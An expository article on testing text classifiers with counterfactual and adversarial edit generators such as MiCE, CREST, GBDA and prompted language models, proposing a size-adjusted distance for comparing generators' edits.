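# Testing a text classifier's robustness with several counterfactual generators

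## What it means for an edit to flip a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that mark film reviews as positive or negative, a task used in much of the research. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), which benchmarks defences against word-swapping attacks, writes the classifier as a function f that maps a text x, a sequence of words, to a label in a finite set. Most such classifiers are now neural networks, and it is hard to tell directly from their millions of internal weights which words decided a given label. People therefore often test how far they can trust a classifier by changing a few words in a text and checking whether the label changes.

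A counterfactual generator is a method or person that edits a text to make the classifier under test, called the target classifier, give it a different label. A flip is a change in the predicted label after an edit, whether or not the new label is correct. A generator's flip rate is the share of texts for which its edit produces a flip.

### The closest text with a different label

The idea of a counterfactual edit comes from work on explaining automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, imagined a bank telling a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns what made the difference without any account of the program's internals. Behind the proposal stands a notion from philosophy, the closest possible world: among all the circumstances in which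 the decision would have gone the other way, the ones that depart least from the facts. For a text x, this becomes a search for

x* = argmin d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

that is, for the text x′ at the smallest distance d from x among all those with a different predicted label. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, use a variant that fixes in advance the label that x′ must receive. With only two labels the variants coincide.

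The answer depends heavily on the choice of d, which for text is usually a count of edits. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) defines an edit as deleting, inserting or substituting a single token, an unbroken chunk of characters such as a word or part of a word. The edit distance between two texts, also known as the token-level Levenshtein distance, is the fewest such edits that turn one into the other. This distance depends on how one splits the text into tokens. *CERT-ED* splits at white space, so replacing a word counts as one edit, whereas a scheme that splits a rare word into three pieces may count replacing it as three.

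Take an invented review, "the plot is dull and the acting is terrible", and an equally invented classifier that labels it negative. It has nine tokens if each word counts as one. Four edits flip the label to positive:

| Edit | Edited text | Change | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the plot is sharp and the acting is superb | dull → sharp, terrible → superb | 2 |
| B | the plot is dull but the acting is superb | and → but, terrible → superb | 2 |
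| C | the script is dull and the acting is terrible | plot → script | 1 |
| D | the plot is clever and the acting is great | dull → clever, terrible → great | 2 |

The classifier made a mistake when it flipped its label on edit C, because a review that calls the script dull and the acting terrible is as negative as the original. Edits A and D turn a bad review into a good one, so the classifier is right to change its label. Edit B produces a mixed review, and careful readers might disagree about its label.

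Huang and colleagues call a classifier robust to r edits at a text x if f(x′) = f(x) for every text x′ within edit distance r of x. If the smallest flipping edit of x has length k, the classifier is robust at x to at most k − 1 edits. In the example, k is 1, because C flips the label with a single substitution and no different text can be closer. The classifier is therefore not robust to even one edit at this text. Someone who had seen only A, B and D would have put the figure at two.

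### Why nobody tries every edit

In principle, a tester could find k by trying all texts at distance one, then all those at distance two, and so on until the label flips. For the nine-word review, the first step is just about possible. With a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, the figure Huang and colleagues assume, substituting one token gives 452,376 texts, deleting one gives 9 and inserting one gives 502,641 distinct texts, for a total of 955,026. There are more than 400 billion texts at distance two.

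Real reviews are longer. The IMDB film reviews that Huang and colleagues used average 231 words, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ texts lie within two edits of a typical one. A classifier that labelled a thousand texts a second would need nearly ten thousand years to label them all. Restricting the edits to synonyms still leaves a very large number of texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), which compares search algorithms for attacks on text classifiers, gives the number of variants as (T + 1)^W − 1 for a text of W words with T possible substitutes each. With ten synonyms per word, the nine-word review has over two billion variants, and the number of variants for a 231-word review has 241 digits.

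Even when there are many possible edits, an algorithm can efficiently find the smallest one that flips some classifiers by exploiting the problem's structure. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so one can rank the inputs by how far each would move the total and change them in that order until the label flips. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) confirms that the smallest change to a perceptron's input can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. This method no longer works for multilayer perceptrons, which arrange such units in layers. The same paper proves that deciding whether k changes are enough to flip a multilayer perceptron's label is NP-complete, using a reduction from vertex cover, the problem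 of choosing the fewest nodes in a network that together touch every link. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) extends the result. It shows that when the classifier is a formula of true-or-false variables, finding a counterfactual is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, under several definitions of a counterfactual. Decision trees are again among the easier cases for some of these questions. The theorems concern the worst case and simplified inputs, so a particular review may still have an easy answer, as edit C shows, but they leave little hope of a general method that is both fast and exact.

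Generators therefore search by rules of thumb. *Searching for a Search Method* notes that these cannot guarantee an optimal solution. Wachter and colleagues had the same difficulty with numerical data. Their optimiser could settle on an answer that was only better than its neighbours, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. Heuristic search alone also lacks the weaker guarantee described in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), under which an algorithm's answer exceeds the true minimum by at most a known factor.

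If a generator's edit flips the label at distance m, then k, the length of the smallest flipping edit, is at most m. The shortest flip from any source gives the best available upper bound on k. A generator's failure to flip a text doesn't give a lower bound, because the classifier may be robust on that text or the generator may have missed an edit that would flip the label.

A lower bound requires a proof that covers every edit up to some length, and such proofs take a lot of computation. CERT-ED obtains lower bounds by changing the classifier. For the IMDB reviews, it makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes about 90% of the tokens in each at random, labels what remains of each copy and takes the most frequent label. A few edits to the original text can alter only some of the shortened copies, so if the most frequent label leads by enough, there is a high-probability guarantee that those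 edits won't change it. The median guarantee on IMDB was two edits, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained convolutional neural networks so that a single run yields a guarantee. On a collection of news articles, they could verify that the label was correct and would survive any single edit for 38.8% of texts, and any two edits for 13.9%. Both methods rely on classifiers built or retrained for the purpose, so someone who audits an existing classifier will usually have only upper bounds.

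### What happens to the right label

Huang and colleagues observe that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, so a few edits may change what a review means. Under the definition of robustness to r edits, a classifier that kept the label negative under every two-token edit of the example would be perfectly robust at that text, but wrong about A and D. Whether a flip counts against a classifier depends on the right label, which is the one careful human readers would give the edited text. Three research traditions work with such small edits, and they differ in what they require of the right label.

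Counterfactual explanations, in the sense of Wachter and colleagues, don't require the new label to be right or wrong, because they describe what the classifier does in either case. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a classifier err, so its label for the edited text must be wrong. The formal definition in *Searching for an Effective Defender* tests for this indirectly. It requires the new prediction to differ from the original text's correct label, and the similarity between the two texts to stay above a threshold. It assumes that a text this similar to the original has the same correct label. If A scores above the threshold, it therefore counts as an adversarial example even though the classifier has labeled it correctly.

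Some authors doubt that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are distinct, since the same search can produce both. Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat the two as formally equivalent, differing only in whether the altered features mean anything to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, responds by imagining a classifier that always gives the right label. It has counterfactuals, because one can still find the nearest input that receives a different label, but no adversarial examples, because no input is mislabelled. The argument seems sound and settles the question of definition, but it is less help with an actual classifier, where someone still has to look at each flip and decide whether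 the new label is wrong.

Freiesleben adds a second, smaller difference. A counterfactual must be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example need only be close enough. Under a strict reading, A, B and D are oddly not counterfactuals, because C is closer to the original, even though C is the edit that exploits an error. Few people who work with text apply the rule so strictly. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a counterfactual should ideally change human readers' judgement as well as the classifier's, which A does and C does not.

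To build contrast sets, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to make small changes to test examples, typically so that the right label changed. The experts worked without consulting a classifier, so that the quirks of one program would not shape the test. In one negative IMDB review, an expert changed the description of a film's premise from "promising" to "perfect" and of its gags from "copious" to "hilarious", then rewrote the verdict to match. The classifier's prediction should then change too. If it stays the same, the edit exposes a missed change, the reverse of the faulty flip that C produces. Gardner and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They also warn that contrast sets can reveal a fault but never confirm that there is none, since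 no expert can label every text in the neighbourhood, a limitation that also applies to generators.

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), a benchmark for counterfactual text generators, uses an inclusive definition that requires a different prediction with minimal changes. It covers both counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks. This definition is sensible for collecting edits in a robustness test, because a tester wants to see C as well as A, but it is poor for counting failures, because it counts A and C equally.

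### How small an edit, and of what kind

A robustness test is meant to find how small an edit can flip the classifier and which kinds of edit can do so. The formula for the closest text covers only the size of the edit. Wachter and colleagues thought that several diverse counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one, and one of their experiments shows why. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then asked what would have to change for each student to receive an average predicted score. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. Someone who saw only the counterfactuals for white students might have concluded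 that race did not affect the predictions. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is not evidence that the feature is irrelevant.

The same can happen with the film review. A generator that replaces only evaluative adjectives might return A. The tester would then record a distance of two and conclude that the classifier responds to praise and blame, as it should. Both conclusions are too favorable to the classifier, because changing one neutral noun is enough to flip the label. A generator that returned only C would get the distance right, but the tester would not learn that praise for the acting can outweigh a complaint about the plot, as it does in B. A tester who uses only one generator may therefore answer both questions badly, and the generator's output may not reveal the problem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that robustness analyses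 always use several methods for this reason, but this helps only if the methods search in different places.

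## How counterfactual generators work and why their edits differ

Four design choices largely determine where a generator searches for edits: how it finds the words to change, what it replaces them with, when it stops, and how much access it needs to the target classifier. Some generators use the classifier's internal weights, others use only its labels or probabilities, and a few don't use it at all. Nguyen and colleagues benchmarked at least one method from each of three families. MiCE and CREST mask words and fill the gaps, GBDA samples from a distribution fitted to the text, and Llama 2, a language model from 2023, follows a prompt.

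### Masking words and filling the gaps

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, paired the target classifier with an editor, T5, a language model that can restore missing stretches of text. MiCE first trains T5 to associate words with labels. For each text and its label, it computes a gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's score for that label responds to a slight change in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. MiCE ranks tokens by the sum of the absolute values in their gradients and blanks out the top 20 to 55%. It then writes the label in front of the remaining text and trains T5 to restore the missing words. After enough training, T5 fills the same blanks differently depending on the label.

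To edit a new text, MiCE swaps the label. In the invented review "the plot is dull and the acting is terrible", the two adjectives would probably have large gradients. MiCE would mask them and write "positive" in front of the text, and T5 might fill in "sharp" and "superb". MiCE uses a four-level binary search to look for the smallest share of tokens, between 0 and 55%, that it can mask and still flip the classifier's prediction. At each level, T5 samples 15 fillings and the classifier labels them all. If a round produces no flip, MiCE keeps the three most promising texts and edits those, for at most three rounds. It returns an edit as soon as one works. Editing an IMDB review takes about 15 seconds. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the edit isn't strictly minimal, since part of it might have been enough.

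*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) keeps MiCE's training recipe for the editor but changes how the generator finds the words to replace. It uses a rationalizer, a classifier with two parts. One part selects a subset of the tokens, and the other predicts the label from that subset alone. Because the two parts train together, the selector learns to keep words that suffice for the task. The user sets a budget, the maximum share of tokens the selector may keep, rounded up to a whole token. A 30% budget allows 70 tokens of a 231-token review. CREST masks the selected tokens, puts the opposite label in front of the text and has T5 fill the gaps in a single pass, with no binary search.

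CREST doesn't use the target classifier to produce or filter edits, so with a given rationalizer and editor, it proposes the same edits whichever review classifier the tester is auditing. A tester can also discard edits that fail to flip the rationalizer's own prediction. Treviso and colleagues found that this raised the share of IMDB edits with the intended label, according to a separate classifier, from 75.8% to 86.4% at the 30% budget.

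### Searching over probabilities instead of words

MiCE can use a gradient to find which tokens matter, but not to choose the new words, because there is no text halfway between "dull" and "sharp" to take a small step towards. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by searching for a distribution over texts. Its method, GBDA, gives each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This takes a matrix of n × V adjustable numbers for a text of n tokens and a vocabulary of V, or 452,385 numbers for the nine-token review with a vocabulary of 50,265. At the start, the original token has most of the probability at each position.

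The classifier then receives a blend at each position, say 90% of the embedding for "dull" and 10% of the embedding for "sharp". Its output changes smoothly as the proportions change, so gradient descent can adjust them. A device called the Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the blends so that they approximate actual draws of single tokens. GBDA adjusts the matrix for 100 steps to reduce a sum of three penalties:

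L = L_margin + λ_lm · L_fluency + λ_sim · L_similarity

The margin penalty is max(s_old − s_new + κ, 0), where s_old is the classifier's score for the original label and s_new is its highest score for any other label. The penalty is zero only when s_new exceeds s_old by at least κ, which Guo and colleagues set to 3, 5 or 10. The fluency penalty, weighted by λ_lm, grows as the text becomes less probable under a language model. The similarity penalty, weighted by λ_sim, grows as the meanings of the text's tokens in context move further from the original.

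Finally, GBDA draws up to 100 complete texts from the distribution, stopping when one flips the classifier. It can only replace tokens. In the example, it could find all four edits, including the change from "and" to "but". However, it could never insert a "not" or delete the complaint about the acting. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suspect it makes the edits less natural.

### Leaving the edit to a language model

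The simplest generator is a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 an instruction, one worked example and the text, and used whatever it returned. The language model determines where to edit, what to write and when to stop, without using the target classifier. Polyjuice, an older method, gives the user more control. It is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on examples of counterfactuals, and the user supplies a control code that specifies the type of edit. It doesn't aim for a particular label, so some of its edits change the classifier's prediction only by chance. Nguyen and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because its need for control codes limits the tasks it can be used for.

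Later methods bring a classifier back into the prompt. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, started from the observation that language models are unreliable when they name the important words in a text themselves. With one such method, Llama 3 8B listed at least some words that didn't occur in the text for 64.5% of news articles. FitCF therefore takes the words from a BERT classifier, a smaller neural network trained on the task. A feature attribution method, which scores each word's contribution to a prediction, picks them out. FitCF then assembles worked examples in four steps:

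1. It groups the texts in the dataset by similarity of meaning and takes those nearest the centre of each group, so that the examples are varied.
2. It prompts the language model to edit each of these texts, naming the words that matter to BERT.
3. It keeps only the edits that flip BERT's label.
4. It puts the surviving pairs into a new prompt, together with the text to edit and that text's own important words.

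The method uses feature importance to choose the words, and clustering and BERT's predictions to choose the examples. The number of examples had the largest effect on the flip rate. With Qwen2.5 72B and LIME attribution on news articles, using five examples instead of ten cut the flip rate from 45% to 18%, while leaving out the important words cut it only to 40.7%. The language model that wrote the edits also assigned the labels, so these rates don't measure how often the edits flip a separate classifier's label. BERT helped to choose the words and examples, but its label did not determine whether an edit counted as a flip.

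If the target classifier is a prompted language model, a tester could try asking it to write its own counterfactuals. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this approach with seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including film reviews, income predictions and school mathematics. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would become a given target, and then answered the rewritten question. The researchers either requested the rewrite directly or had the model first identify the parts of the question that led to its answer and then change only those.

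In one math problem, a care package starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, and someone triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and doubles the total, which makes 16 pounds. Llama 70B solved this correctly. When asked to edit the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the initial 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22 (3.5 would have given 25). It then solved its own version and answered 26. On these math problems, most models gave the target answer to their own edited version in fewer than 10% of cases. They did much better on most other tasks, though the results depended on whether the earlier conversation was still in the prompt when the model gave its final answer. Keeping it there raised Llama 70B's success rate from 67% to 99% on one dataset and lowered it from 90% to 77% on another.

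Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report that smaller models tended to reach the target label more often than larger ones. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern on both of those datasets, where the 8B version succeeded 6% and 33% of the time, so I would not choose a generator by size on this evidence. The experiment does establish that a language model cannot be relied on to locate its own decision boundary. A self-written edit is therefore only a candidate, and the tester has to run the classifier on it in a fresh session, with no hint of the expected answer in the prompt.

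Another option is to have the language model revise its failed edits, as iFlip does in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026). The language model writes an edit, and the target classifier, here BERT, labels it. If the label is the intended one, iFlip returns the edit. Otherwise the language model receives the failed edit with feedback and rewrites it, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's probability for the label it currently assigns, a list of the words that most influenced the classifier, or the language model's own critique of its edit.

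Retries seem to matter more than the content of the feedback. On IMDB reviews, with the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 as the writer, a single direct prompt flipped BERT on 58.5% of texts. Repeated attempts without feedback flipped 96.4%, and adding a written critique, the best single type of feedback, raised this to 98.4%. The single prompt came from a different method, so its wording may explain part of the gap. As feedback, a random list of words did slightly better than the words ranked highest by the attribution method SHAP, 97.0% against 96.8%. Feedback helped more on a harder task, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another and the generator may edit only the first. Retries alone flipped 50.8% there, compared with 66.0% when the generator was given the classifier's probability and 67.2% when it was given random words. Even the runs without feedback depend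 on the classifier, because iFlip stops once the classifier's label changes. Without this stopping rule, later rewrites undid some successful flips.

| Generator | Where it edits | What it writes | When it stops | What it needs from the target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Tokens with the largest gradients | T5's fillings for the new label | At a flip | Weights |
| GBDA | Wherever gradient descent shifts the probabilities | Single-token substitutes | At a sampled flip, after optimising for a margin | Weights |
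| CREST | Tokens that a separate rationalizer selects | T5's fillings for the new label | After one pass | Nothing |
| Polyjuice | Where the user or the model chooses | Text of the requested edit type | After one pass | Nothing |
| Plain prompt | Where the language model chooses | The language model's wording | After one answer | Nothing |
| FitCF | Where the language model chooses, with words from BERT as hints | The language model's wording | After one answer | Nothing, unless it takes BERT's place |
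| iFlip | Where the language model chooses, sometimes with hints | The language model's wording | At a flip or the round limit | Labels, and more for some feedback |

### What each choice does to the edits

A gradient picks out what this particular classifier uses, whether or not a reader would care about it. One IMDB review praised the acting, the characters and the comic moments, and ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier called the review negative. A person asked to make the same review negative would probably change the praise too. Ross and colleagues then looked at the 902 of 5,000 reviews where MiCE had changed no more than 5% of the words. High ratings were among the items it removed most disproportionately when aiming for a negative label, and low ratings when aiming for a positive one. The classifier had apparently learned to rely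 on the rating and could ignore the rest of the review.

The same paper compares MiCE with the experts who wrote the contrast sets. On 76 reviews where both edits flipped the classifier's prediction, the experts changed about 15% of the words and MiCE about 18%. But on average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the words that the experts had changed. This mismatch is not a fault in either, because the experts wanted to change the correct label, while MiCE is designed to change only the predicted one.

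Prompted models edit more like the experts. Nguyen and colleagues show the shortest IMDB review that all their generators and human editors managed to flip. All of them replaced "terrible" and "trash", though with different words. Llama 2 and the humans also rewrote "screwed up", while MiCE and CREST left it unchanged. GBDA also replaced an irrelevant number. A language model without access to the classifier can use only the meaning of the text, so it tends to change whatever a reader would call decisive, including phrases that don't have to change to flip the classifier's prediction. CREST is somewhere in between because its rationalizer has learned which words predict the label in general, but not which ones the target classifier relies on.

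The iFlip experiments suggest that listing the classifier's important words in the prompt only partly closes this gap. Attribution feedback was generally the weakest kind of feedback, probably because the language models didn't keep to the listed words and often rephrased whole sentences. Pointing them to the most important words instead of the least important ones raised the flip rate by about 1% on average and reduced the amount of editing by 11%. This controls the edits much less tightly than a mask, which lets the editor change only the masked words.

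The way a generator chooses replacement text can double the size of its edits while barely changing the flip rate. When Ross and colleagues withheld the labels from T5, both in training and in editing, MiCE still flipped 99.4% of IMDB reviews but changed 36.9% of the words instead of 17.3%. Without labels to steer T5 toward the target class, MiCE had to mask more text before a replacement flipped the prediction. GBDA's fluency penalty visibly affects its wording. Given a news item about the European Commission and accession talks with Turkey, GBDA moved a classifier's label from world news to business by writing "eurozone Union" for "European Commission" and "Barcelona" for the second "Turkey". Without the penalty, it flipped the same item with a mention of Uber and fragments such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". A tester would learn from the first edit that the classifier associates the eurozone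 with business, but the second would mostly show that it mishandles garbled text.

Some generators also change the length of the text, which GBDA can't do by more than a few characters. Treviso and colleagues ran Polyjuice on IMDB reviews that averaged 184 tokens, and its versions averaged 95. If such an edit changes the classifier's prediction, it may be hard to tell whether the new words or the missing half of the review caused the change.

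The stopping rule determines how far past the classifier's decision boundary an edit lands. MiCE stops once the classifier changes its label. Among the generators that Nguyen and colleagues compared, only MiCE left a noticeable number of texts with a probability near 50% for the new label. GBDA optimises for a margin of κ, so it tends to overshoot by design. A prompted model or a human stops when the text seems to fit the new label. An edit that stops early gives a tighter upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that flips the label, but other classifiers or readers may not assign the new label to it. Treviso and colleagues ran MiCE against one classifier and had another label the results. The second classifier gave the intended label to 72.1% of the IMDB edits from the binary search, and to 83.2% when MiCE masked a fixed 50% of tokens instead. Masking a fixed 50% also changed more of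 the text, about 65% rather than 20%.

Edits found using one classifier's weights can also fool another classifier. Guo and colleagues fitted GBDA's distribution to a classifier built on GPT-2, then drew texts from it until one flipped a BERT classifier, whose weights the method never used. BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell from 93.0% to 8.5%, with an average of 116 texts tried per review. Lowering the weight on similarity made the edits more aggressive and helped them transfer. Some of those edits may have changed the right label too, since the similarity penalty discourages this without ruling it out. Still, the two classifiers evidently respond to many of the same edits, so a tester who has access only to a classifier's labels can use gradients from a substitute.

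### Many ways across one boundary

The decision boundary is the dividing line between the texts to which a classifier gives one label and those to which it gives another. A simple calculation shows why several generators can cross it and still have little in common. Suppose the classifier of the invented review adds up a score for each word and answers "positive" when the total is above zero, and suppose the review stands at −1.0. Let the substitutions raise the total as follows:

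| Substitution | Gain |
|---|---|
| dull → sharp | 0.7 |
| dull → clever | 0.6 |
| terrible → superb | 0.9 |
| terrible → great | 0.8 |
| and → but | 0.3 |
| plot → script | 1.1 |

Edits A, B, C and D gain 1.6, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.4 respectively, so all four flip the label. Every part of each edit is needed, because no single substitution in A, B or D reaches 1.0 alone. Crossing the boundary requires only a large enough total gain, which can come from different words.

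A longer text can be edited in many more ways. Suppose a review again scores −1.0 and has 20 words that would each raise the score by 0.3 if replaced. Changing the label takes four replacements, and there are 4,845 ways to choose four words out of 20. With three possible substitutes for each word, that makes 392,445 different four-word edits. Two generators that picked their four words at random would share 0.8 of a word on average, and in 38% of cases they would share none.

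Actual generators don't pick at random. Two methods that rank words by similar criteria will overlap far more than random picks would, and a single method that always starts from the top of its own ranking will keep returning to the same few of the 4,845 combinations, however many texts it edits. In a neural network, the effect of replacing one word also depends on the others, so a pair of changes may flip the label although neither seemed important by itself. A gradient computed at the original text can miss such a pair, but GBDA may find it because it recomputes its gradients as the blends change.

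### Choosing generators that differ

The number of generators is therefore a poor measure of how much of the boundary a test explores, because generators can share an editor or a way of locating words to change. MiCE and CREST use the same kind of editor with the same training recipe, so if both mask the same adjective, they will probably fill the gap with similar words. MiCE and GBDA write differently, but both follow the target classifier's gradients. If that classifier is robust where its gradients are large and weak where they are small, both may miss its weaknesses. When a plain prompt, FitCF and iFlip run on the same language model, they all rely on its vocabulary and on what it has learned about what makes a review negative.

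I would first choose generators by how they locate words, because that determines which weaknesses a test can reveal, and then vary the editor. A tester with access to the weights could combine MiCE or GBDA with a prompted language model that never consults the classifier, and add human edits if the budget allows. Of the two, only MiCE can insert and delete words, so using both is worthwhile where such edits matter, as with negation. The computing time is modest, about 15 seconds per review for MiCE and 20 seconds per text for GBDA as their developers ran them. Without the weights, a reasonable set would be iFlip, which needs only labels in its simplest form, a GBDA distribution fitted to a substitute classifier, and CREST. The last two both involve a separate model trained for the task, but they locate words differently and use different editors.

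A generator's settings deserve as much attention as the choice of method. In the experiments of Treviso and colleagues, raising CREST's masking budget from 30% to 50% doubled the normalised edit distance on IMDB, from 0.33 to 0.66, and raised the share of edits with the intended label from 75.8% to 93.2%. For a language model, the main setting is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. When Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 write two versions of the same review, the versions differed by an average of 28.3 tokens at a temperature of 0.2 and 61.6 at 1.0, while the quality of the writing hardly changed. A test report that gives only the model's name therefore omits a setting that can greatly change the edits.

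A tester can therefore also get some variety with little effort by running one generator several times. Repeated runs at a high temperature will vary the wording of the edits and may vary their location, but they can't add what the method leaves out. For example, raising the temperature doesn't give a prompted model the classifier's gradients, and changing T5's masking limit doesn't add a check for whether a reader would believe the result. Different designs don't guarantee different edits either. On a short review with two strongly negative adjectives, every generator is likely to change those two, so the tester still has to compare the edits.

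## Measuring how similar two generators' edits are

Most published scores for counterfactual generators compare each edited text with the original. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024), for example, rates five methods on flip rate, closeness to the original and fluency. Such scores can't show whether two generators change the same words.

The plainest way to find out is to take the edit distance d(a, b), where a and b are the two generators' versions of a text x. Averaged over N texts, the distance between the generators is

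(1/N) · Σ d(aᵢ, bᵢ).

Nguyen and colleagues use this average to compare generators. They also use it, under the name "diversity", to compare two versions from the same generator.

This measure is flawed because it grows with the size of the edits. Suppose two generators each replace 100 tokens of a 231-token review. They share 70 positions and write the same new word at 35 of them. Their versions still differ in 95 tokens. Another two generators each replace five tokens, with no position in common, and their versions differ in only ten. By this measure, the pair with no edits in common looks more than nine times as similar as the pair that shares most positions. Nguyen and colleagues found the same effect in real edits. On IMDB reviews, diversity correlated with distance from the original at 0.93, probably because small edits leave little room for variation.

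*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text, which makes long and short texts comparable. This does not change the ratio between the two pairs in the example, because both edited a 231-token review. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) defines the Levenshtein distance in single characters rather than tokens, so replacing "dull" with "sharp" counts as five edits instead of one.

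### Adjusting for the size of the edits

One way to get from a to b is to undo every change in a, which restores x, and then make every change in b. The direct route can't be longer than this detour. Nor can it be shorter than the difference between the two distances from x, because otherwise one could reach the more heavily edited version through the other in fewer steps than its own distance from x. Together these limits give

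|d(x, a) − d(x, b)| ≤ d(a, b) ≤ d(x, a) + d(x, b).

The upper limit is a natural yardstick, since the distance reaches it when the two edits have nothing in common. Dividing by it gives the size-adjusted distance, which is not an established term:

size-adjusted distance = d(a, b) / (d(x, a) + d(x, b)).

The ratio is 0 for identical versions and 1 when the direct route is as long as the detour. In the example, the heavy editors score 95/200, or 0.48, and the light editors score 10/10, or 1, so the ratio ranks them correctly.

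The adjustment can also reverse a published ranking. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, diversity on IMDB reviews is 61.6 tokens for Llama 2 and 48.4 for MiCE, so Llama 2 ranks as more varied. But Llama 2 also made larger edits, averaging 73.9 tokens to MiCE's 38.5. Dividing each diversity figure by twice the average edit size gives about 0.42 for Llama 2 and 0.63 for MiCE. These ratios are rough, because the average sizes cover only edits that flipped the classifier. Still, MiCE seems to vary more from run to run relative to how much it edits.

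When one generator edits much more than the other, the size-adjusted distance is high even if the larger edit includes every change in the smaller one. If a changes five tokens and b makes the same five changes plus 45 more, the distance is 45 and the size-adjusted distance is 45/55, or 0.82, which is the lowest possible value for edits of these sizes. A tester should therefore report the average size of each generator's edits alongside the size-adjusted distance.

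The comparison also needs a rule for texts that a generator returns unchanged. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models for counterfactuals in six languages. On average, the models returned 6.7% of texts unchanged in a topic classification task and 2.1% in an inference task. If only one generator does this, the size-adjusted distance is 1, however sensible the other edit is. If both do it, the formula divides zero by zero. It is cleaner to leave such texts out and report how many there were.

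A tester must also choose between averaging the ratio over texts and dividing the total distance by the total size of the edits. Suppose two generators make the same one-token edit to one review and unrelated 50-token edits to another. The average of the two ratios is 0.5, while the ratio of the totals is 100/102, or 0.98. Averaging gives every text the same weight, so it suits questions about typical texts. A tester who has only the published average distances and edit sizes can compute only the ratio of the totals.

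### Separating positions from words

When edits only substitute words, we can work out exactly what the distance counts. Let A be the set of positions that a changes and B the set that b changes, with sizes |A| and |B|. Among the positions in both sets, let s be the number where a and b have the same new word, and t the number where they have different new words.

The two versions differ wherever only one generator made a change, which is at |A| − s − t positions for a and |B| − s − t for b. They also differ at the t shared positions with different words. They agree everywhere else. Adding up the differences gives

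d(a, b) = |A| + |B| − 2s − t.

Agreement on both the position and the word thus lowers the distance by two, and agreement on the position alone lowers it by one. Now let S be the number of steps that the direct route saves over the detour through x:

S = d(x, a) + d(x, b) − d(a, b) = 2s + t.

The number of shared positions is s + t, so it lies between S/2 and S. It equals S/2 when the generators always choose the same word at a shared position, and S when they never do. The same range applies to averages over many texts, so a reader who knows only the average distances can estimate the average number of shared positions to within a factor of two.

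Applied to the four edits of the invented film review, with its nine tokens, the formula gives these results:

| Pair | Positions changed by both, out of those changed by either | Same new word at shared positions | d(a, b) | S | Size-adjusted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| A and D | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
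| A and C | 0 of 3 | none shared | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A and B both replace "terrible" with "superb", but A also changes "dull" while B changes "and". A and D change the same two adjectives but use different positive words for both. Both pairs have a distance of 2 and a size-adjusted distance of 0.5, but a tester would learn quite different things from them. A and D test the classifier's response to the same two words, while A and B also test whether it responds to a conjunction.

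A tester should therefore report the overlap of positions and the agreement on words separately. The overlap of positions is the number of positions that both generators changed divided by the number that either changed. The agreement on words is s/(s + t), the share of positions changed by both where the new word is the same. A size-adjusted distance below 0.5 guarantees that some of the new words match, because generators that edit identical positions but never agree on a word score exactly 0.5. At 0.5 or above, a tester can't separate the two kinds of agreement from the distance alone.

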